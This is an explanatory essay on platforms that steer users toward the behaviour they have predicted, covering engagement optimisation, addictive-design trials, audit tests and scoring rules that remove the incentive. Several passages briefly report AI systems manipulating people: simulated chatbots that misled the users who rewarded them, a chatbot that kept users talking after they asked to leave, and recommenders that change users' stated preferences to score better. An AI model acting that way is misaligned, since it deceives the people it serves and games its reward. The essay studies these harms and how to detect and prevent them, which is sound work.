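In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan question the assumption behind engagement optimisation that people click on what they like. Their mathematical model describes a user with an impulsive self, which responds to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which considers whether the visit is worthwhile. In the model, the platform observes only how long the user stays.

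In a simplified example, the first clip a user watches is worth 10 cents to them, and each later clip wastes 2 cents' worth of their time. On reflection, the user would stop after one clip, but after each clip there is some chance that they will watch another on impulse.

| Chance of carrying on after each clip | Average clips watched | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8 cents |
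| 80% | 5 | 2 cents |
| 90% | 10 | −8 cents |

If a platform made its clips more tempting, viewing would rise from 2 clips to 10, but the user would go from benefiting to being worse off. The user's reflective self might then delete the app, and viewing would fall to zero. Until then, the platform's figures would look the same as if it had made the clips better. The platform could also predict the user's viewing perfectly without learning that they wished they had watched less.

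Smitha Milli and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter (now X) in an audit published in 2025. In February 2023 they collected posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for about 800 users, along with posts those users would have seen in a chronological feed, and asked the users about each post. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed.

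Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had chosen, though they slightly preferred its choices overall. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry. But it also contained fewer posts from the other political side, because people don't much want to see those either.

Experiments on self-control suggest that people use social media more than they would like to. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. They let some participants set daily limits on their own apps, without paying them for it. Participants given this option used the apps 16% less over the following 12 weeks. People happy with their usage would have had no reason to set limits that stopped them.

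The economists also paid some people to use the apps less for three weeks. These people were still using them less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that lack of self-control accounts for 31% of social media use. Unlike the 16% drop, this estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

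### Products that look better than they are

The economist Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors model a related problem in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025). In their model, some products are "glossy": they seem better than they are, and people take a long time to find out. A platform can learn which products are glossy from data on many users, while each user has only their own experience.

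Suppose a platform can offer 100 users either a plain gadget or a glossy one, and users can't tell beforehand which is better. The plain gadget satisfies 50 of them, and the other 50 discover its faults within a month. The glossy gadget is good enough for only 20. If its gloss wears off in a week, 80 users are disappointed by the end of the month, so the platform does better with the plain one. If the gloss lasts a year, nobody is disappointed in the first month, and the platform earns more from the worse product.

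In a model by Acemoglu and his colleagues, better data helps users when a product's gloss, the appeal that hides its faults, fades quickly, and harms them when it lasts. More choice can leave users worse off, because the platform has more glossy products to pick from. The researchers did not measure how often this happens. But the model fits one form of predict-then-modify, since a platform could truthfully tell a seller that people will buy a gadget and keep it, then ensure that they do by choosing the one whose faults stay hidden longest.

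### The trials over addictive design

In 2026, American courts heard claims that engagement optimisation harms young people. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman when she was a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay her $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

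Her trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that most of the later test cases have ended without a verdict. In July a plaintiff settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap and dropped the case against Meta. By 2 November all four companies had settled with two teenagers whose joint trial was about to begin. The terms are confidential, and a settlement is not an admission of liability.

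The largest settlement came on 26 August, eight days into a federal trial of claims by several states. Meta agreed to pay most US states up to $17 billion over ten years and to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta will impose a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts them. It will also hide like counts and offer a feed without personalisation. The Illinois Attorney General says Meta must interrupt young users after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

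*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that about 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and together paying a matching amount. Even the full sum would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The time limits could cost Meta more than the payments if they lead teenagers to use its apps less often.

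Witnesses in a separate Tennessee case disagreed about whether "addiction" is the right word. A Meta safety executive said she couldn't rule out addiction but had seen evidence only of "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). A psychologist testified that social media use can produce behaviour that looks like addiction, and that it is a challenge for 15% to 20% of his patients (Law360's *Social Media Use Has Addiction Hallmarks, Meta Jury Told*). His patients had already sought help, so the figure doesn't apply to users in general.

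Instagram's top data scientist also told the jury that the company's goal was more "sessions" by teenagers, not more time in the app, though he admitted that time had risen as well (Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). Either goal differs from making a forecast come true, because a teenager who used the app more than Instagram expected would still count as a success.

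One verdict under appeal is weak evidence of how much harm these designs do. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences because a plaintiff can't easily show that a particular feature harmed her. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win because they fear a massive verdict. Eric Goldman, of Santa Clara University, said that settling test cases defeats their purpose, since the lawyers never learn what juries would have decided.

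### "But people like these services"

People do value social media highly. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues asked Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to give it up for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. Millions of people also pay for Amazon Prime and use it often, and most gamblers never develop a serious problem.

But people can demand a high price to leave a service they wish didn't exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their friends stayed, yet they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave together. The corresponding figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. Many students seemed to use the apps mainly to avoid being the only one missing out.

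The 2020 study also paid some users to leave Facebook and compared them with others who stayed. Those who left reported slightly better wellbeing, by 0.09 standard deviations, and later wanted less money to leave again. A much larger experiment around the 2020 US election found smaller improvements in emotional state, of 0.06 standard deviations for leaving Facebook and 0.04 for leaving Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

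Researchers disagree about how to interpret such small averages. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski calculated in 2019 that digital technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing, which makes fears of a crisis across that generation seem exaggerated.

However, an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If 5% of users lost one standard deviation of wellbeing and everyone else were unaffected, the average loss would be 0.05 standard deviations, close to what the election experiment found. No one has shown that the harm is spread this way, but the lawsuits and RTM's case are about people who say they belong to such a minority. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots, which misled only the 2% of users who rewarded them for it, would also barely have changed an average.

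These experiments also tested leaving a whole service. A person who quits Instagram loses messages from friends along with the endless feed, so the results can't show whether infinite scroll itself is harmful.

### Autonomy and sameness

Manipulation can harm people even if they don't lose money or feel worse. The philosophers Daniel Susser and Beate Roessler and the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. A person who buys the wrong washing powder because of such influence may be satisfied with it, but someone else has partly made the decision for them.

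*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reports that some critics dismiss research on dark patterns as "academic handwringing" about hard selling, which is also common in ordinary shops. They have a point about the simplest tricks, since a shop can also put up a misleading "last few left" sign. But a shop assistant can't test thousands of sales pitches and keep the ones that work best on a particular person. People can also walk away from a pushy assistant, but they can't resist a design they haven't noticed.

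Autonomy is hard to measure, but researchers can sometimes observe when a company overrides it. In the chatbot experiment, most of the people who kept talking had repeated that they wanted to leave. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study set limits that they would otherwise have exceeded. In both cases, people's own statements or choices showed what they wanted, so the researchers didn't have to decide what was good for them.

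Pushing people toward a prediction would be an especially clear case of this problem. A manipulative seller wants people to do something in particular, whereas a platform protecting its accuracy would want them to do whatever it had predicted, and would resist if they changed their minds. Someone trying to drink less, for instance, would be a source of error. Nobody has measured how often people would object, because there is no known case to ask them about.

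Shmueli and Tafti also expect users to become more alike when platforms push them. The nearest evidence from real users is an experiment on about 900,000 Spotify users, which David Holtz and colleagues published in 2020. Some users saw podcasts that Spotify had chosen for them based on the music they played, while others saw podcasts that were popular with people of their age and gender. The personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by 29%. They also made each person's choice of podcasts about 12% less varied, but the choices of the whole group became about 6% more varied, so users did not all narrow their listening to the same podcasts. Holtz and colleagues did not test whether the narrower choices made people easier to predict.

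## How can a customer or an auditor detect it?

An insurer that sees an average squared error of 29 in a platform's demonstration can't tell from that number how the platform achieved it. The platform may have a good model, or it may have picked drivers who are easy to predict, since it chooses the sample. It may also have pushed drivers toward its predictions, which cut the error from 168 to 29 in the earlier example. Receiving the predictions in advance would not rule out pushing.

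### Working back to the true error

Shmueli and Tafti conclude that a customer who knows the error with pushing probably could not calculate what it would have been without pushing. The customer would need to know the average push, the model's bias, and the noise variance before and after the push. The platform can estimate the average push, but some of the other quantities are difficult or impossible to estimate.

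Suppose the insurer somehow learns that the push added 10 minutes on average. An error of 29 could still come from the original model, which has a bias of −10 and would have an error of 168 without pushing. It could also come from a better model with a bias of −6, a noise variance of 9 that the push doesn't change, and a model variance of 4. Without pushing, that model's error would be 49.

Shmueli and Tafti advise customers to ask for the error that the platform estimated when it tested the model, before it pushed any users. This is sensible, but that figure also comes from the platform, so the insurer would need someone else to check it.

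### What an ordinary A/B test misses

The insurer might already run A/B tests on the platform, for example to see whether a weekly safety message reduces phone use. Shmueli and Tafti argue that such a test is unlikely to reveal the push. Random assignment spreads the pushed drivers evenly across both groups, so the push changes both averages equally and cancels out when they are compared. They conclude that the push affects neither the test result nor its statistical significance.

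This is true of the difference if the push adds the same amount to everyone's phone use. But a platform that steers each driver toward a fixed prediction pushes hardest on the drivers furthest from it. If the message works, it moves drivers away from a prediction of 30 minutes, and the platform pushes them back.

| What the platform does | Minutes without the message | Minutes with the message | Measured effect |
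|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't push | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Adds 10 minutes for everyone | 30 | 26 | −4 |
| Closes half of each driver's gap to 30 | 25 | 23 | −2 |
| Closes the whole gap | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The claim about significance also needs a condition, because significance depends on noise. With 50 drivers in each group and a noise variance of 64, the four-minute effect is 2.5 times its standard error. If the platform adds 10 minutes for everyone and reduces the noise variance to 25, the same effect is four times its standard error. If it instead closes half of each gap, it halves both the effect and the typical spread between drivers, so the ratio stays at 2.5. The insurer would then get an equally significant result but underestimate the effect of its message by half.

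Distorted test results might not make the insurer suspicious, because it could easily blame the message. It would notice a problem only if it had tested the same message on drivers the platform hadn't pushed. On advertising platforms, delivery software chooses who sees each version of an ad, so pushed users might not be evenly spread across the versions.

### When the sample agrees and everyone else doesn't

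A customer wants to apply what it learns from a sample to many more people. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how badly this can go wrong when people react to predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample do what the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. For example, a company might test a route-planning app in San Francisco, where drivers trust the app and make its predictions come true, then release it across the whole Bay Area, where drivers do the opposite of what it predicts. The paper calls the misleading sample an "empirical echo chamber".

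This can happen without anyone arranging it. In Shmueli and Tafti's scenario, the accuracy disappears once the pushing stops, even if the wider population doesn't defy the predictions. But customers often buy predictions so that they can prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose the insurer pays its new drivers to use their phones less, and they cut their use by 15%, from 20 minutes to 17. The error then rises from 168 to 237. It was 29 in the demonstration, so part of the increase since then comes from the insurer's success in reducing phone use.

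Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse a model can do on new people than on those in the sample. The limits are tighter when the sample is larger and the range of possible models is narrower. They are looser when more of the sample reacts to the predictions, when behaviour is more sensitive to changes in the model, and when the company repeatedly retrains the model on people who have already reacted. Above a certain sensitivity, the part of the limit due to retraining grows exponentially with the number of retraining rounds.

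Of these, the share of people who react matters most to a customer. If that share stays the same, the limit doesn't shrink to zero, however large the sample. A platform that had pushed everyone in its showcase sample could not make the demonstration trustworthy by including more drivers. Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the original model, trained before anyone reacted, and estimating from later samples how many people will react.

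A 2% sample of German labour market records from 1975 to 2017 illustrates the limits. Many public employment services predict who will stay unemployed for a long time and offer scarce training places to those at highest risk. If the training helps someone avoid long-term unemployment, the prediction for that person turns out to be wrong.

Their first calculation covers 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (about 3%) had a change in at least one recorded characteristic. The researchers treated these as the people who reacted, and calculated with 95% confidence that the model's error on all job seekers would exceed its error in the sample by no more than about 0.3. They measured error by logistic loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A forecaster who gave everyone a 50% chance would score 0.69, so 0.3 is a wide margin. About 0.02 of the margin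 comes from the limited size of the sample and 0.29 from people's reactions.

In a second calculation, on 41,585 people, they simulated training those with the highest predicted risk, varying the share trained from 1% to 50%, and assumed the training always worked. The limit became looser as more people received training. With the constants in their appendix, it is above 5.6 even at 1%, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee. The records also don't include any predictions job centres made at the time, so the 1,816 people may have changed for other reasons. The researchers present both calculations only as illustrations.

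### Tests that could reveal a push

The insurer could start by making it harder for the platform to push users toward the behaviour it predicted. The platform would deposit its predictions with a third party before the week began and keep them out of the software that sends notifications. But it could recover them by rerunning its model, so the third party would need to inspect the notification software or control the model.

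The insurer could also wait until the week is over to choose its sample. The platform might deposit predictions for 100,000 drivers, and the insurer would then pick 500 of them at random. To be sure of influencing those 500, the platform would have to push all 100,000.

A randomised trial would be more direct. After the platform deposited its predictions, the third party would randomly divide the drivers into a group that the platform may influence and a protected group that it may not. A ride-sharing app has to send some notifications, for instance when a passenger is waiting. The protected group could receive only those, or also receive others according to a fixed rule that ignores the predictions. If the error were 29 in the first group and 168 in the protected group, the insurer would learn that the platform was pushing drivers toward its predictions, and how accurate the predictions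 would be without the push.

A gap between the groups would not prove that the platform intended to make its predictions look more accurate, because notifications meant to increase engagement could also happen to bring phone use closer to the predictions. But those notifications would tend to increase phone use for most drivers, whereas predict-then-modify would increase it for some and reduce it for others. The insurer could look for this pattern by comparing the two groups at each level of predicted use.

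If the platform stopped pushing everyone during the trial, the two groups' errors would match, but the insurer would still get an accurate measure of the predictions. The errors would also match if the platform secretly pushed the protected group too, and this would mislead the insurer. The third party would therefore need to check which notifications the protected drivers received. Rodemann and colleagues note that control groups are often unavailable when a company uses a model throughout its system. A demonstration before a sale is easier to control because it involves fewer people.

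The protected group's error may also depend on the service its drivers receive. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models users who adapt to an algorithm, such as Uber drivers who cancel low-paying rides once they learn they won't be penalised. It shows that data collected under one algorithm may not reliably predict behaviour under another. The insurer should therefore ask the platform to give the protected group a service as close as possible to the one drivers will have after the sale.

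A customer or an auditor can also measure the outcome off the platform, for instance with a device in the car. This would expose a platform that had changed only what its own log records. Facebook's voting message, for example, increased clicks on the "I Voted" button far more than it increased voting. But if the platform had changed how people actually drove, the device would record the changed behaviour and the predictions would still look accurate.

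Finally, the insurer can keep checking the predictions after it buys them. If the platform stopped pushing drivers after the sale, the error in the driver example would jump from 29 to 168. A sudden jump would be more suspicious than a slow rise, but it could also happen because new drivers differ from the sample or because the insurer itself is trying to reduce phone use. The check also comes late, since the insurer may already have used the scores to set premiums, and it would not detect a platform that continued to push everyone.

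### How many drivers a trial needs

Suppose the insurer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real push. A standard approximation gives the number of drivers it needs in each group:

n = 7.85 × (V₁ + V₂) ÷ D²

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the squared errors in the two groups, and D is the difference between their average squared errors. If the errors follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the variance of the squared errors is 2v² + 4m²v.

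In the driver example, the protected group's errors have a mean of −10. If we treat both noise and model variance as differences between drivers, the errors' variance is the sum of the two, 68. The variance of the squared errors is therefore 2 × 68² + 4 × 100 × 68 = 36,448. For the pushed group, whose errors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 29, it is 2 × 29² = 1,682. The average squared errors differ by 139, so n is 7.85 × 38,130 ÷ 19,321, or about 15.5. The insurer needs 16 drivers in each group, although a few dozen would be safer because the approximation is rough for such small groups.

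Smaller pushes are much harder to detect. If the difference halves and the variances stay the same, the insurer needs four times as many drivers to detect it.

| What the push does | Error without pushing | Error with pushing | Drivers per group, comparing squared errors | Drivers per group, comparing average errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 minutes and reduces noise | 168 | 29 | 16 | 8 |
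| Adds 5 minutes | 168 | 93 | 74 | 43 |
| Adds 1 minute | 168 | 149 | 1,473 | 1,068 |
| Adds 2 minutes, correcting a bias of −2 | 72 | 68 | About 9,600 | 267 |
| Reduces noise only, with an accurate model | 64 | 25 | 49 | Can't detect it |

The last column is for comparing the average errors without squaring them, which shows whether the push moved drivers up or down overall. This comparison needs far fewer drivers when the bias is small. But it misses a push that brings drivers closer to the prediction from both sides, so the insurer should make both comparisons.

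### What outsiders can learn

Researchers and journalists have no contract with the platform, so they can't insist on a protected group. They can run some experiments with browser extensions, as Powermeter did when it rearranged volunteers' search results. An extension can record what people see and click, but not the predictions a platform has sold or the reward its software is set to maximise. An extension on a computer also can't control notifications on a phone.

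Open platforms give outsiders stable access to data and let them build modified versions of some features. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) points out that this makes it easier to audit how a platform ranks posts. Researchers might also be able to run a trial with a protected group themselves, but only on open platforms.

An auditor may be able to estimate a platform's influence without an experiment, using records of what people watched and what the platform recommended. Cheng and colleagues worked out when this is possible. In one of their examples, a rise in Bitcoin's price leads people to watch more videos about cryptocurrency, and the platform then recommends more of them. Two people who watched the same videos this week may get different recommendations because they watched different ones last week. The auditor can estimate the effect of the recommendations by comparing what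 these two people watch next.

This method works only if outside events change people's viewing in at least two successive periods and the platform's recommendations respond to those changes. It also assumes that only the recent past matters. It would show that recommendations change behaviour, but the auditor would still need the predictions to find out whether the platform was steering people toward them.

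Such records have become harder to get. A 2022 article by Greene, Martens and Shmueli in *Nature Machine Intelligence* examines the barriers academics face in studying how platforms modify behaviour. Since then, X withdrew free access to its research interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that representatives of several platforms were reluctant to share data directly, and that some alluded to possible legal action against researchers.

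### Data access under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to some of this data. Its strictest rules apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. These services must assess the risks they create, pay for independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, and *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision's lessons about researchers' access.

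Article 40 of the Act treats public and non-public data differently. Platforms may supply public data on request, offer a research interface or let researchers collect the data automatically, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). Notification records and the predictions a platform sells would normally be non-public, so a researcher would have to become a "vetted researcher" to get them. Applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

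An insurer therefore couldn't apply, and an academic could do so only to study a "systemic risk" to the EU or a platform's efforts to reduce one. Applicants must show that the data are necessary and proportionate for this purpose, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that oversees most of the largest platforms. Systemic risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so a study of platforms that endanger drivers might qualify, but a study of whether a platform had misled a bakery chain about its accuracy probably wouldn't.

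Vetting has been slow. To study TikTok, one team applied through the official portal on 28 October 2025, the day it opened. On 19 February 2026 it learned that it had failed five of the seven criteria, as it recounts in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Among other things, the regulator wanted more evidence of the team's independence and data security. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission (2026). They had approved none by 16 September, according to a talk given that day by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS and summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

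Approval would not guarantee quick access either. The law firm Matheson explains that a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request, enter mediation, or challenge the request under Irish law.

Researchers must also decide what data to request without seeing a platform's internal systems. To investigate predict-then-modify, they would need dated predictions, a record of the notifications each user received, and the reward the notification software was trained to maximise. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns's notes describe these as "underdeveloped and highly superficial". Researchers have also asked for data from platforms' A/B tests, which could show how strongly notifications affect behaviour.

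In late 2026, the largest platforms published a new round of the independent audits that the Act requires. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the audits as covering systemic risks such as illegal content and threats to children's safety. An auditor could assess those risks without checking the accuracy of the predictions a platform sells.

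## What would prevent it?

A platform has reason to push users toward the behaviour it predicts only if it gains from accurate predictions, and it can do so only if it has some influence over users. Remedies can remove the gain, limit the influence, or make someone pay for the harm. Removing the gain is the most fundamental remedy, because a platform that earns nothing from steering users has no reason to look for ways around the rules.

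### Keeping forecasts away from the software that influences users

The simplest design rule is to keep issued predictions out of the reward of any system that influences users. In the driver example, the notification program would never receive the 30-minute forecast, and its reward would not depend on how closely a driver matched that forecast. The program might still change how much people use their phones, but it would no longer aim for 30 minutes.

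The rule has to cover managers as well as software. If managers try several versions of the notification program and keep the one that makes the insurer's scores look most accurate, the forecast still influences the notifications through their choice. Bonuses for accurate forecasts could have the same effect.

Short-sighted training, which rewards only immediate results, is another way to stop software from learning to change users, but tests by Krueger and colleagues showed that it can fail. The researchers often prefer to remove an incentive to change people rather than add an incentive to keep them as they are, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

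Some technical advice could make steering more likely. Fybish and Susnjak survey dozens of algorithms for models that affect their own data. Some of these algorithms search for the performatively optimal model, which rewards steering users if the platform can influence them. An engineer who adopted one to fix falling accuracy could accidentally build something close to predict-then-modify.

### Penalising changes in what users want

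Carroll and colleagues tried adding an incentive to leave people's tastes alone. They measure how far a recommender has moved someone by valuing the items the person chose in two ways:

distance = sum over all steps of (value by current tastes − value by "safe" tastes)

Safe tastes are the tastes a person would have had if their tastes had changed in a way the designers trust. If a video is worth 8 to someone now but would have been worth 3 under their safe tastes, that step adds 5 to the distance between the two sets of tastes.

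The researchers defined safe tastes in two ways, as the user's original tastes and as those the user would have developed with random recommendations. They then trained a long-horizon recommender to maximise the value of its items, giving equal weight to the user's current, original and random-feed tastes. Engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but value measured by original tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and by random-feed tastes from −1.09 to 4.57. The simulated results were almost as good when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users built from past clicks.

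The penalty worked less well when the recommender was trained to optimise only the next step. Such a recommender can't account for its later effects on users' tastes, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

The method's weakness is that it requires deciding which changes in users' tastes are safe. If the standard is users' original tastes, a recommender is penalised for helping someone discover jazz. Random recommendations aren't a neutral standard either, because a random feed from a catalogue full of angry videos would also be full of them. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

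*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total, compared with a baseline system. If preferences are hidden, a company can compare what people do in the same situation under each system. This comparison would suit the driver example because phone use is easy to measure. Suppose the platform could change each driver's phone use by no more than 2 minutes a day from what it would be under the standard notifications. If noise stayed the same, the best push would reduce the error from 168 to 132, compared with 68 without the limit. The platform would lose most of its gain, and the drivers would be much safer.

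A platform can also rank content by what users say they want instead of what they click. On Twitter, this made the feed less angry but also showed people fewer opposing views. Ranking this way weakens the incentive to exploit impulses, but Krueger and colleagues point out that software trained on people's feedback can also improve its results by changing what people say they want.

### A bedtime campaign that backfired

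Even a well-meant push can strengthen the behaviour it is supposed to reduce. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly assigned 10% of users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed.

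The researchers compared 100,000 users in the campaign with a control group of 100,000. Those in the campaign spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more overall. Only 18% of them received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Among people who received one because of the campaign, late-night use almost doubled. Eight weeks later, the campaign group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

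The researchers think the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. The campaign produced new data on how people responded to these videos, and the recommender then showed more of them, along with related content such as games and anime. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't apply to, stayed the same. The researchers say the data are consistent with this explanation, but they can't fully rule out that the celebrities simply made the app more attractive.

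A safety message to drivers could go wrong in the same way. To prevent this, the platform could keep responses to the message out of the program's training data. It should also measure phone use during the campaign and for weeks after it ends.

### Scoring rules that don't reward steering

The customer can also change how it scores forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Squared error is proper as long as the forecaster can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse the case where a forecast does affect the outcome in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

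One of their examples is a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. In a simplified version, worried readers withdraw their money, so the chance of a run is 0.3 plus half the forecast. A forecast of 0.6 is accurate, since it leads to a chance of 0.6, and its expected squared error is 0.24. But a forecast of 1 leads to a chance of 0.8 and an expected squared error of 0.20. The newspaper therefore gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, which is untrue and makes a run more likely.

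Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no outcomes, a customer can bring the best forecast as close to honest as it likes, provided the forecast has limited influence. One rule that does this is

score = e^(kp) × (1/k + y − p)

where p is the forecast, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and k is a positive number the customer chooses. With k = 10, the newspaper would forecast 0.70 and the chance would be 0.65. With k = 100, the figures would be 0.61 and 0.605. The researchers also prove that no rule can achieve this for every case with more than two outcomes.

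These results concern influence through the forecast itself, not through notifications the platform sends afterwards. Under the rule above, the score is higher if the event happens, whatever the forecast. If an insurer used this rule to pay a platform for predicting accidents, the platform would have a financial incentive for every driver to crash.

The insurer needs a rule that leans the other way. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied "principal-aligned" rules, under which forecasters never gain from actions that hurt the customer. The insurer can make squared error into such a rule by adding a fixed charge of 1 for each accident:

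penalty = (y − p)² + y

The charge doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty is still the best policy. But the platform no longer gains by causing an accident, even for a driver with a score of 0.7:

| What the platform does | Expected squared error | Expected penalty with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the driver alone | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Causes an accident | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Prevents an accident | 0.49 | 0.49 |

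The drawback is that the platform would want a higher fee to accept the charge, because some accidents will happen whatever it does. Shi and colleagues found that, in the worst case, the extra cost of a principal-aligned rule grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

A shop could do the reverse and pay a bonus for each sale. But this can't help the bakery chain, which wants the platform neither to raise nor to lower sales. If a rule strictly rewards honest forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" must increase with the forecast probability of "yes". This difference can be zero for at most one forecast, so with any other forecast the platform prefers one of the outcomes.

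*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a general limit on ordinary scoring rules. One of its solutions is to estimate the gap between the forecast and the true average, so that a forecaster gains nothing by making people more predictable. For example, the insurer could multiply the errors for two drivers with identical records instead of squaring each one. Noise that is unrelated between the two drivers averages out of the product. In the main driver example, the platform would start with an error of 104 instead of 168, and a push of 10 minutes would reduce it to 4. The platform would no longer gain by making drivers more alike, but it would still gain by moving them toward a biased forecast.

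Boeken and colleagues also favour conditional forecasts. The platform might forecast how much a driver would use the phone with no notifications, with three a day and with ten. If the insurer also knew how many each driver had received, the platform couldn't present the effect of extra notifications as a good forecast. However, the platform might still choose the number of notifications that makes drivers most predictable.

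*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies a similar problem, in which an adviser misleads a client into choosing the more predictable option. Its solution is to use at least two forecasters and subtract the average score of the others from each one's own score. A more predictable outcome raises all their original scores equally, so the gain cancels out. In toy experiments, software trained this way made more accurate predictions and lost manipulative behaviour it had already learned.

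Hudson assumes that forecasters affect the outcome only through the client's choice. The method would be dangerous to use with platforms that can influence drivers directly. If one platform predicts 30 minutes of phone use and its rival predicts 20, the first platform's squared error minus its rival's is 500 − 20y, where y is the actual number of minutes. This difference falls as y rises, so the first platform would benefit from every extra minute the driver spent on the phone, even beyond 30.

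*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. In practice, a customer would need the right to carry out those audits.

### What a customer can put in the contract

The insurer could pay only for accuracy on a group of drivers protected from pushing, so that the platform earns nothing by pushing the others. The contract would need to give a third party the right to check how the platform treated the protected group. It could also require the platform to disclose every notification it sends to drivers it has scored, and the rewards that its notification software is trained to maximise. Requiring the platform to refund the insurer if errors rose sharply after the sale would discourage it from faking the demonstration.

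A shop that wants more sales would do better to pay for the extra sales the platform causes, which it can measure with a randomised trial. But the platform would then have a reason to discourage sales in the control group, which would make its effect look larger, so a third party would have to check both groups.

Customers who want to prevent an outcome could pay for preventing it rather than predicting it. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar idea from medicine, causal alignment, which means judging a model by both its accuracy and whether it improves patients' health. They point out that this may require expensive trials, and that someone must decide which outcomes are desirable.

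Few customers could get all these terms. A large insurer choosing between several sellers could insist on them, especially before signing a long contract. Governments could put them in their tenders. A small shop that advertises on Google or Meta has to accept the standard terms. It may be able to use Meta's lift tests, but it can't inspect the software that chooses who sees its ads. Small businesses might do better by negotiating through a trade association.

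Business customers who benefit from steering have no reason to ask for such terms. A shop and a platform could even agree to push shoppers into buying, and the shoppers would have no say because they aren't parties to the contract.

### What EU law covers

Neither the EU nor the United States appears to have a law aimed specifically at predict-then-modify, but several laws would cover parts of it.

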